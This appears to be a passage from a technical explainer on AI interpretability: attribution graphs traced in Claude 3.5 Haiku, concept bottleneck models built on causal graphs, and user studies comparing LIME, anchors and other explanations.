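where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection. The arrows into a unit add up to its total input, and the unit is active only if this total exceeds a threshold. Because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, the method removes those with little influence on the output. Researchers then group units with similar roles by hand.

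### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" units activate "Texas" units, and "capital" units activate units that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" units and the capital-naming units then activate "say Austin" units. Arrows also run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step path.

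Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" units weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the units for naming a capital. Suppressing "capital" did the reverse. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" units from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that "Texas" mediates the answer, which an importance score for the word "Dallas" couldn't have shown.

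The arrows don't show whether "Texas" and "say a capital" are both necessary for "say Austin". Suppose two arrows into a unit each carry 3. If the unit's threshold is 4, both sources are needed to activate it, but if it's 2, either is enough. The arrows are the same in both cases, just as the coefficients were the same in the two logits $-4+3x_1+3x_2$ and $-1+3x_1+3x_2$. To find out whether both sources are necessary, a researcher can look up the threshold in the replacement model or suppress the sources one at a time.

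### When a combination gets its own node

An attribution graph can show a combination if a single unit stands for it. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku solves 36 + 59 with one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the sum. The first path contains units that are active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these activate units for answers ending in 5.

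The model can't skip this step, because a unit's total input is a sum without interactions. Imagine a unit that reads two numbers and should be active whenever they add up to 5. Write $p(a,b)$ for its total input. Since $p$ is a sum of one term for each number,

$$p(1,4)+p(2,3)=p(1,3)+p(2,4).$$

If both terms on the left exceed the threshold, at least one term on the right must too, so the unit is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs intermediate units for particular pairs of digits.

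In such a graph, the reader learns about the interaction from the node's label. Ameisen and colleagues could label the addition units reliably because they could test them on all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. A plot of the results shows a unit's activity for every pair of numbers, which amounts to its structural equation for this task. When they had only examples of text that activated a unit, they made many mistakes, such as taking a "6 + 9" unit for one that stands for any sum ending in 5. Most units in a language model deal with vaguer matters than addition, for which no complete test exists.

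Interventions supported the two kinds of path but not every detail. When the units for the final 6 were suppressed, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. But suppressing the units for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does.

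Part of the model's computation is missing from the graph because the transcoder is imperfect. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5% for the 18-layer model. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the prompt's influence on the output ran through units, and error nodes interrupted the rest. When Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal back to those words.

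Smaller graphs are easier to read but explain less. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, meaning roughly that known nodes accounted for 87% of the input to the important ones. The default setting produced a graph with 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting time spent checking it with interventions. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

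The checks by intervention are encouraging but coarse. Across many pairs of units in the 18-layer model, the graph's predicted influence of one unit on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of switching the first unit off. However, when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the results were similar one layer later but grew less similar in later layers. In the case studies, they usually changed whole groups of units and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also chose the range of layers where the change had the most effect.

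The method also leaves out one of the main ways in which parts of a text interact. How strongly a model attends from one token to another depends on a product of information from both positions, but the method treats attention as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention through interactions between units.

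Each graph also covers just one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces" in a joint review with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. According to the review, several groups have reproduced many of the original findings, including the "Texas" step, on small open models.

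### Follow-ups and critiques

Computing the graphs is no longer the most demanding step. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that it takes from a few seconds for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion, though it follows only the 7,500 most influential units. These times don't include training the transcoders. People still do much of the interpretation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also reads images, and human experts derive the final circuit from each graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group the units automatically, which would reduce this work.

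Other studies test how well the graphs match the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026) draws causal graphs for an image generator and switches off single nodes in the original to see whether the others respond as predicted. It reports a match about as good as in a related test on a language model, but the 86 target nodes came from its own case studies and aren't an independent sample. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement model for a small language model chose the same token as the original in 98.7% of cases. The paper concludes that a poor replacement model can't explain why it found no circuit for one of the tasks at that size. This conclusion is too strong, because a replacement model can produce the same outputs as the original through different internal steps.

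*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, demonstrates this with a small logical model whose steps are known in advance. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced a computation with several steps with a sum of single steps, so the graph left out the intermediate variables. The paper argues that the usual penalty on active units encourages such shortcuts. The penalty in *Circuit Tracing* is consistent with this, because it is smaller for one unit that writes to two layers than for two equally strong units that write to one layer each.

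Evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but the paper reports cases where a cross-layer transcoder and separate transcoders for each layer gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a milder example. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" units, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to units in the first layer. The reduced graph is easier to read, but it can hide real steps, such as "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" units that reinforce each other.

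Arrows in a causal graph are supposed to show mediation well, but an arrow from "Dallas" straight to "Austin" may be misleading. The model may really take that shortcut, or the transcoder may have left out a step that the model takes. Telling the two apart requires an experiment on the original model.

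## Models that predict through a causal graph of concepts

Researchers reconstruct an attribution graph from a trained network, and they may get some of its steps wrong. Developers can instead build a causal graph into the model, so that its predictions must follow the graph's arrows. These models extend the *concept bottleneck*, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020.

In a concept bottleneck, a neural network first takes the input, such as a chest X-ray, and estimates how likely each concept is to be true. A simpler second part then computes the prediction from these estimates. A user who knows that an estimate is wrong can correct it and rerun the second part.

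An ordinary concept bottleneck model has a flat graph, in which every concept has an arrow to the prediction and none to another concept. If the model computes the prediction as a weighted sum of the concepts, the explanation is another list of weights. If it uses a neural network instead, the concepts can interact, but people can't read how they do. A flat graph can also mislead people about causes in the world. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough". A reader might conclude that coughing less would lower the risk of cancer.

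### How a correction spreads

When concepts can cause one another, a correction also changes the concepts further along the arrows. Take a small graph with made-up numbers, in which smoking leads to bronchitis, and bronchitis or another lung disease leads to breathlessness. Write $s$, $b$ and $l$ for the probabilities of smoking, bronchitis and the other disease, and let $\sigma$ convert a score to a probability:

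$$b=\sigma(4s-2),\qquad d=\sigma(3b+3l-2),$$

where $d$ is the probability of breathlessness. The patient doesn't have the other disease, so $l=0$. The network wrongly estimates that the patient is probably not a smoker, and a doctor corrects this:

| Step | Smoker | Bronchitis | Breathlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Doctor sets "smoker" to 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
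| Doctor also sets "bronchitis" to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |

The first correction changes two later values and reverses the prediction. The second cuts the only path from smoking to breathlessness, so the value for "smoker" no longer affects the prediction. In a flat model with the same equation for breathlessness, correcting "smoker" would not change the prediction, because the estimate for bronchitis would stay at 0.17.

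Correcting a concept doesn't change the estimates of its causes. If the doctor set "breathlessness" to 1, the estimate for smoking would stay the same. This is right for an intervention, but it means that a known symptom doesn't improve the model's estimate of the cause. Stochastic concept bottlenecks, a related design without arrows, let a correction change every correlated concept.

### Causal Concept Graph Models

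Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, treat the target as one more concept, and the model can learn the arrows during training. At first, any concept may depend on any other, which would make the calculation circular. To avoid this, the model computes each concept twice:

1. An encoder turns the input into two vectors per concept, one for "true" and one for "false".
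2. The model makes a first estimate of each concept from its own vectors and mixes the two accordingly. An estimate of 0.8 gives 80% of the "true" vector and 20% of the "false" one.
3. It multiplies the mixed vectors by the weights of the arrows.
4. For each concept, a small neural network combines the weighted vectors of the other concepts into a second estimate.

After training, the model no longer needs the first estimates of concepts that have causes. It estimates the root concepts from the input, then their children, and continues along the arrows to the target.

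The loss has three parts. The first penalises errors in the first estimates, and the second penalises errors in the second ones. For the second part, the causes take their true values from the training labels. This keeps the network from relying on the exact values of the estimates, which could contain hidden information. The third part discourages loops in the graph:

$$\operatorname{Tr}\Bigl[\bigl(I+\tfrac{\beta}{k}A\circ A\bigr)^k\Bigr]-k.$$

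Here $A$ is the table of arrow weights, $k$ the number of concepts, $\beta$ a positive constant and $\circ$ entry-by-entry multiplication. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries, which grow only if some path returns to its starting point. With two concepts and $\beta=1$, a single arrow of weight 1 gives a penalty of 0, while arrows of weight 1 in both directions give a penalty of 0.5. The model also drops arrows whose weights are below a threshold. If a loop remains after training, the model removes its weakest arrows.

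Developers can also supply the graph. In a second version, Dominici and colleagues ran a separate search on the concept labels and fixed the resulting arrows before training.

### Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models

The graph in *Causal Concept Graph Models* describes how the model reaches its predictions, and it may differ from cause and effect in the world. De Felice and colleagues want their model's graph to match cause and effect in the world. They get this graph from experts or from an automatic procedure that combines data with background knowledge, and they keep it fixed while the model learns.

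An encoder produces a separate vector for each concept. For every concept with causes, a small network called a *hypernetwork* turns this vector into weights. The concept's value is then the weighted sum of its causes, converted to a probability. For breathlessness in one of their medical examples, this gives

$$p_{\text{breathless}}=\sigma\bigl(\theta_1\,p_{\text{bronchitis}}+\theta_2\,p_{\text{either}}\bigr),$$

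where "either" means tuberculosis or lung cancer. The weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ can differ from patient to patient. The model estimates root concepts directly from their vectors and ignores any concept that isn't a direct or indirect cause of the target.

Training penalises errors in the target with a weight of 0.2 and errors in the concepts with a weight of 0.8. It also randomly replaces some estimates with the true values, so that the model learns to respond to corrections.

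### Whether the equations can be read

The two systems differ in how much they show about interactions. In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, the equations are neural networks, so Dominici and colleagues convert them into readable rules. They list the possible combinations of a concept's causes, record the model's most frequent prediction for each, and turn the resulting table into a logical rule. For dSprites, a set of simple images of shapes, one rule is "label = large and red", which shows that the model combines the two concepts to predict the label.

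However, the rules are summaries that leave out the information each concept receives directly from the image, and this information can change individual predictions. In the model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the rule for "mouth slightly open" is "false". If the model recognises open mouths at all, it does so using the information that the rule leaves out. Dominici and colleagues mention that developers could instead use linear or logical equations from the start.

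De Felice and colleagues' equations are readable for each input, but they are only weighted sums of the causes. A correction changes the values of the causes but not the weights, which depend only on the input. For a given patient, the causes of a concept therefore never interact on the score scale, although they can on the probability scale. If the correct rule is the XOR of two causes, no fixed pair of weights gives the right label for all four combinations, so at least one "what if" prediction must be wrong. The weights can vary across patients in any pattern, but that pattern is in the hypernetwork, which nobody can read.

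The weights can also be hard to interpret. De Felice and colleagues describe a patient for whom the model predicts lung cancer with a probability of 0.99 but no breathlessness. "Bronchitis" has a positive weight, but "either" has a stronger negative weight that decides the result. Taken literally, these weights mean that a serious lung disease prevented breathlessness. More likely, the hypernetwork computed from the input that the answer was no and output weights that produced it.

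### Accuracy compared with flat models

De Felice and colleagues tested their model on nine datasets. Five are samples of 10,000 cases from well-known networks of causes and effects, on lung disease (Asia), proteins (Sachs), car insurance, patient monitoring (Alarm) and hail (Hailfinder). Since these have no images, the researchers compressed the concept values with a neural network and added noise to create the inputs. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions of the target:

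| Data | Ordinary network | Flat bottleneck, weighted sum | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 71.0 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Sachs | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| Insurance | 66.8 | 67.1 | 66.4 |
| Alarm | 62.8 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Hailfinder | 72.0 | 72.2 | 74.1 |
| Coloured digits | 91.2 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| Celebrity photos | 75.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Birds | 60.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 80.0 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

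The causal graph model loses little accuracy, and on the photos and X-rays it is more accurate than the flat bottleneck. But the flat model in this table passes on only one number per concept. Concept embedding models, which are also flat but use a vector for each concept, reached 74.7% on the photos and 80.1% on the X-rays. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the vectors than from the causal graph.

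Dominici and colleagues measured the average accuracy over all concepts and the target. A model with a learnt graph scored 99.4% on dSprites, 78.2% on CelebA and 93.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.5%, 79.6% and 94.9% for an ordinary network. A flat bottleneck was slightly better on the first two datasets but worse on CIFAR-10, at 92.2%.

### Gains from corrections

The main advantage of these models should appear when users correct them. Dominici and colleagues first disturbed the inputs so that the models made more mistakes, then corrected the concepts one group at a time. On CelebA, seven corrections to the graph model raised the accuracy of the remaining concepts and the target by about 15 percentage points. Flat models needed every concept corrected for a similar gain. Three or four corrections to the graph model raised accuracy on the target alone about as much as ten or eleven corrections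 to the flat models.

The first comparison favours the graph model by design, because in a flat bottleneck a correction can't improve another concept. Dominici and colleagues also chose the order of corrections differently, starting with the concepts that had the most descendants in the graph model and those with the worst estimates in the flat models. De Felice and colleagues also found higher accuracy after fewer corrections, but when they corrected single concepts, predictions of the target improved about as much in the flat models as in theirs. The clearest benefit is therefore for users who care about the intermediate concepts, such as a doctor who wants the right diagnosis as well as the right prognosis.

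A graph can also prevent a model from using a misleading concept. In one test, De Felice and colleagues coloured all odd digits green in the training images and all even digits green in the test images. Every model learned to rely on colour and did badly on the test images at first. Their model's graph had an arrow from the number to whether it was odd or even, and none from the colour. When the researchers supplied the correct number, their model's accuracy in classifying digits as odd or even rose to about 90%, a larger improvement than in any flat model.

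Training also affects how strongly the model responds to corrections. Dominici and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the model when changing one concept has a large effect on others. On dSprites, the average effect was 17.5 percentage points with this term and 6.9 without it, while accuracy was nearly the same. The size of an effect therefore partly reflects the developers' settings, so it isn't a measurement of how strongly the concepts affect each other in the world.

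### Information that bypasses the concepts

A causal graph explains a prediction only if the information passes through its concepts. Even a flat bottleneck can violate this, a problem called *leakage*. Its estimates are probabilities, so the network could use 0.91 for "bronchitis" in one kind of patient and 0.93 in another, and the second part could learn to use the difference. Using only 0 or 1 would remove the decimals, but the model would lose accuracy if the concepts don't cover everything that matters.

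Both graph models compute a separate vector from the input for every concept, which lets more information reach the predictions without passing through the concept values. Suppose "bronchitis" is 0.5 for every patient. If the hypernetwork produces a weight of 8 for some patients and −8 for others, the scores are 4 and −4, and the probabilities of breathlessness are 0.98 and 0.02. The graph shows an arrow from bronchitis to breathlessness, but the value for bronchitis contains no information about the patient. De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any prediction function for any graph, and the proof relies on the weights being free to vary with the input.

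Their experiments suggest that the model uses this route. When they removed every concept except smoking from the Asia data, the flat bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, while the graph model reached 70.8%. One yes-or-no concept can't provide that much more information in one model than in the other, so most of the difference must come from the vectors. Dominici and colleagues report a similar result on synthetic data, where their model's accuracy was 85.5% with 90% of the relevant concepts missing and 85.0% with none missing.

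In another test, De Felice and colleagues altered every arrow in the graph by reversing it, removing it or adding another. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on all five networks. They present this as robustness to errors in the graph, but it also means that high accuracy is not evidence that the graph is right.

Leakage limits how far such a model can guarantee fairness. In an invented hiring task with CelebA photos, applicants counted as "qualified" if they were attractive, or wore lipstick and heavy makeup. They counted as "should be hired" if they were qualified and had a pointy nose. When De Felice and colleagues fixed "qualified" at a set value, changing "attractive" no longer affected the hiring decision, though it still did in the flat models. Dominici and colleagues also found no remaining effect in a similar test on all four of their datasets.

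These zeros follow from the design, because fixing "qualified" cuts the only path between the two concepts. But the tests change the value of "attractive" without changing the photo, so the vector for "should be hired", which is computed from the photo, may still contain information about attractiveness. To check for this, an auditor would need to compare photos that differ in attractiveness, with the intermediate concepts held fixed.

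### The cost of labels

Concept models also need far more labels than ordinary classifiers. CelebA has more than 200,000 photos with 40 labels each, and bird datasets often have more than a hundred labels per photo. Banks and hospitals rarely have data with this many labels.

Language models can reduce this work. For the chest X-rays, De Felice and colleagues asked GPT-4o for relevant concepts and removed any that were too long, too similar to others or too rare in the images. A second model, trained on X-rays and their descriptions, measured how well each concept matched each image, and an algorithm divided the results into "present" and "absent". Training therefore needed no human labels for the concepts. However, the automatic labels may be wrong, and concept accuracy measured against them shows only how well the trained model reproduces those labels.

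### The search for the right graph

If no expert can supply the graph, an algorithm has to find it. Three variables allow 25 possible graphs without loops, and ten allow about $4.2\times10^{18}$. A computer that scored a billion graphs per second would need more than 130 years to try them all, so practical methods search only a small part of this space. De Felice and colleagues use *greedy equivalence search*, which starts without arrows and repeatedly adds the connection that most improves the fit to the data. It then removes connections as long as that improves the score. Dominici and colleagues adjust all the arrow weights together during training. They couldn't run their separate graph search on CIFAR-10, which has more than a hundred concepts, because it would have taken too long.

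Even a perfect search can't always find the directions of the arrows in a causal graph. Suppose 40% of a bank's applicants have high incomes and low debts, 40% have neither, 10% have only high incomes, and 10% have only low debts. These data fit a graph in which income affects debts, so that 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners end up with low debts. They fit equally well if debts affect income, so that 80% of people with low debts and 20% of the rest end up with high incomes. Data from more applicants wouldn't show which graph is right.

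Data can reveal the direction of some causal connections. If income and having a guarantor are unrelated among all applicants but both help people get loans, then low earners who got a loan are especially likely to have a guarantor. This pattern suggests one arrow from income to the loan and another from the guarantor to the loan. Greedy equivalence search keeps the directions that such patterns determine and leaves the other connections without arrowheads.

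In Dominici and colleagues' results, models with conflicting graphs have nearly the same accuracy. In their CelebA model with learnt arrows, "attractive" leads to "wearing lipstick", while the graph from the separate search reverses that arrow. The two models' accuracies are 78.2% and 78.4%. On dSprites, the learnt graph reverses the arrow from an object's shape to its size and leaves out the arrows from its position to its size and colour. The separate search found the correct graph, yet both models were about 99.4% accurate. Dominici and colleagues accept this because their graph is meant to describe the model. But people can't use such a graph to find out what wearing lipstick changes in the world.

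An algorithm may also wrongly draw an arrow between income and debts if a third variable that affects both is missing from the data. Many search methods assume *causal sufficiency*, meaning that no such common cause is missing. *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warns that any causal explanation depends on this assumption, and that someone could deliberately use a wrong graph to make a biased system look fair.

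### Language models that suggest arrows

To settle the open directions, De Felice and colleagues ask a language model. For each connection without an arrowhead, it retrieves relevant documents and chooses between the two directions or no causal link. It answers ten times, and the most frequent answer counts. In the test with the coloured digits, this step removed the false connection between colour and parity that the search had found in the data. The table gives the number of wrong connections compared with the true graph:

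| Network | Concepts | True arrows | Flat bottleneck | Search only | Search and language model | Language model only | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 9 |
| Sachs | 11 | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 | 20 | 18 |
| Insurance | 27 | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 | 351 | 117 |
| Alarm | 37 | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 | 543 | 222 |
| Hailfinder | 56 | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 | 107 | 513 |

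Most of the improvement over the flat graph comes from the search. The language model helped a lot on Sachs but hardly at all on the two networks with the most arrows. It can only judge connections that the search leaves undecided, so it can't add a missing one or reverse a wrong arrow. The language model did worse than random guessing on four of the five networks when used alone and without documents. It got all 351 possible pairs of concepts wrong on Insurance, a result so extreme that the prompt or the scoring may be partly responsible.

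The success on Sachs is also less impressive than it looks, because the retrieved documents included the paper that the network comes from. Without documents, there were 12 errors instead of 7. A newer language model, GPT-5, reduced the number to about 3, but all five networks are standard examples that may have been in its training data. A bank would have no published graph of its own customers for the model to use.

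More data reduces errors, but only up to a point. On Asia, the errors fell from six with 100 cases to one with 1,000, and then stopped falling. On Hailfinder, they fell from 56 with 100 cases to 22 with 5,000, and doubling the data to 10,000 cases made no difference.

### Explaining an existing model

Developers who don't want to replace their model can train a second one to imitate it. DiConStruct, which Ricardo Moreira and colleagues published in 2024, distils a black box into a causal graph that links concepts to the black box's predictions. The original model and its accuracy stay the same. But the imitation may give different predictions, or it may reach the same ones in a different way, as the replacement model behind an attribution graph can. De Felice and colleagues add that DiConStruct learns its arrows only from observational data, so it can't determine their directions either.

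*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Causal Concept Wrapper Network, which keeps most of the original network and replaces its final part. An encoder turns the network's internal state into one vector per concept, and a new output layer uses only these vectors. A vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can describe how it appears. The researchers apply the method to aircraft control, a driving game and bird photos.

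The graph is flat again, with no arrows between concepts, but training shapes the effects of the concepts on the output. *Necessity* requires that switching on an absent concept doesn't change the output. *Sufficiency* requires that the separate effects of the concepts that are present add up to the correct output. *Independence* requires that the separate effects of all the concepts add up to their joint effect. With two concepts, the loss for independence is

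$$\bigl[f(11)-f(10)-f(01)+f(00)\bigr]^2=I^2,$$

the square of the interaction defined earlier. The loss is therefore 1 for the AND of the two concepts and 0 for their average.

The method therefore makes flat explanations more accurate by training the network to avoid interactions between concepts. If Rountree and colleagues' training fully succeeded, a list with one effect per concept would account for the whole output. This suits a pilot who wants to know how much "climb" and "lag pursuit" each contributed to a manoeuvre. But if the right action depends on a combination of concepts, the penalty tends to make the output less accurate. An interaction can also remain without appearing in the list, because the encoder receives the whole situation as input and can give "climb" a different vector during a lag pursuit. The effects would still add up, although the effect of "climb" would depend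 on both concepts.

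## What people understand from scores, rules and graphs

Researchers can prove that an explanation is correct, but they need experiments to find out whether it helps people understand the model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used two tests that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person knows the output for one input and predicts it for an altered version. Other researchers ask people to alter the input themselves so that the output changes.

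Anchors seem better suited to the first test, because an anchor gives no prediction for an altered input that lacks one of the anchor's words. A reader can still apply a list of scores to such an input, though the result may be wrong when features interact.

### The original study of anchors

After their experiment with simulated users, Ribeiro and colleagues studied 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students first saw ten predictions without explanations and predicted the model's output for ten new people. They then saw one explanation and predicted ten more outputs, and did the same after a second explanation. Each student saw LIME explanations for one dataset (income or repeat arrests) and anchors for the other.

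The students also predicted how a system would answer 20 questions about each of two photos. In all the tests, they were supposed to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision here means the percentage of their answers that were right, and coverage the percentage of questions they answered:

| Data and number of explanations | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Coverage, LIME | Coverage, anchors | Seconds per prediction, LIME | Seconds per prediction, anchors |
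|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Income, two | 89.9 | 87.4 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Arrests, one | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Arrests, two | 72.9 | 95.8 | 63.1 | 45.4 | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| First photo, one | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second photo, one | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 | 11.1 | 3.7 |

Students with anchors were faster in every row and usually much more precise. They were slightly more precise with LIME in two rows, after two explanations on income and after one on arrests. On the first photo, students were less precise with LIME than the 61.5% they reached without any explanation. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors. Many said that a rule was easier to apply than a set of weights, especially when they had to combine several explanations.

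Because the students could abstain, precision alone doesn't show how much they understood. Multiplying it by coverage gives roughly the share of all questions that they answered correctly. With one explanation on the income data, this was 61% for LIME and 43% for anchors, but students also got 28% of the questions wrong with LIME and none wrong with anchors. LIME had the higher share of correct answers in all six rows. If each wrong answer cancelled out a right one, anchors would be ahead in three rows and LIME in the other three.

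Ribeiro and colleagues prioritise precision because people who are often wrong about a model don't understand it well. This is reasonable, but the same is true of people who can predict the model in only a quarter of cases. The study shows that anchors help people recognise when they know the answer, which is useful when mistakes have serious consequences and someone else can handle the remaining cases.

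The sample was also small. Only about 13 students saw each type of explanation on each dataset, so the precision of 100% comes from about 56 answers. All of the students knew some machine learning, so the results may not hold for people who don't, such as a typical loan applicant. On the arrests data, the students' precision was already 83.1% before they saw any explanation, perhaps because they could often guess the real outcome and assume that the model had predicted it correctly.

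### A stricter test

Hase and Bansal designed their study to avoid these problems. They chose test inputs so that the model was right on half and wrong on half, so guessing the true answer would not help participants predict the model's output. Participants had to answer every question. For the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the test. For the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for altered inputs, first without and then with explanations of the original predictions.

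The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal left out three of them, two who did badly on a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten students took part twice, so there were 39 tests with 2,166 responses in total. The inputs were sentences from film reviews and rows from the income data. Besides LIME and anchors, Hase and Bansal tested three other explanations:

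- The *prototype* method shows the most similar example from a set that the model has learnt, along with importance scores.
- The *decision boundary* method shows a series of edits that changes the prediction.
- The *composite* explanation combines all the others.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The first two columns of figures divide the responses by dataset, and the last two divide the same responses by test:

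| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

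Only LIME on the income data and prototypes in the counterfactual test had effects clearly above zero. Anchors helped less in the forward test, which should suit them, than in the counterfactual test, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude much from this. The difference may be partly because participants couldn't look at the explanations during the forward test, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learnt. Requiring an answer every time also removes the main advantage of anchors, because participants have to guess whenever the rule doesn't apply.

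Even the result for LIME is not very secure. It is one of ten results from five methods and two datasets. If no method had any effect and the ten results were independent, at least one would look this convincing about 13% of the time. The study also can't show that LIME is better than anchors on the income data, because the six-point gap between them is smaller than either margin of error. It could have missed many real effects of about five points. It does rule out, at least for students like these, that anchors improve accuracy by 20 points when people have to answer every question.

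### When the rule no longer applies

One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows why a sufficient subset can fail to help with a counterfactual question. The model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The anchor no longer applied, so participants couldn't use it to predict that the label would change to negative.

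LIME did no better. It gave the three changed words such small weights that a reader would have expected the label to stay the same. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish between sufficient and necessary factors. Contrastive subsets would provide some of this information, since they contain features that can alter the prediction when changed, but the study didn't include them.

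Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME averaged 4.8 for film reviews and 5.4 for income, while anchors averaged 3.9 and 5.0. The 2018 poll had the opposite result, though the same students had used both methods in that poll.

The ratings didn't predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, when a participant rated an explanation 5 instead of 4, the chance of a correct answer changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The range for income was almost the same. A small connection is possible, but a developer can't find out whether an explanation works just by asking users whether they like it.

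### Weights, trees and memory

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a much larger comparison. Their explanations described the whole model instead of single predictions. The weights came from a linear model and the rules from a decision tree, both of which imitated a neural network, so the results don't apply directly to anchors.

In the first part of the study, 24 students thought aloud while they used the explanations. Some roughly multiplied weights by attribute values, mostly for the attributes with the largest effects. Others noted only whether each weight was positive or negative and whether the attribute was high or low. With the tree, students compared one attribute after another with its threshold until they reached a prediction. When the tree was no longer on the screen, some remembered the wrong threshold or forgot which attribute came next.

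In the main study, 340 people predicted how neural networks would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes, over 27,600 trials. Weights helped most with the wines, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, while rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. Accuracy in forward simulation, which means predicting the output, fell significantly when people had to apply the rules from memory instead of reading them. People also did worse when they had to change an attribute to get a different prediction than when they only had to predict the output.

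The difference between wines and mushrooms fits the argument that a list of scores works well for a nearly additive model and badly for others. But an effect can be non-linear without any interaction, for example if only mushrooms of medium height are poisonous. A linear model also imitates a network less accurately when the network isn't linear. People may therefore have understood the mushroom weights and still made wrong predictions, because the weights were wrong.

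The counterfactual task allowed people to change only one attribute. This keeps the task simple but leaves out the cases where interactions matter most. For example, if a bank lends to anyone with a guarantor or a high income, an applicant with both loses the loan only if both change, so even people who understood the rule perfectly would have no correct answer.

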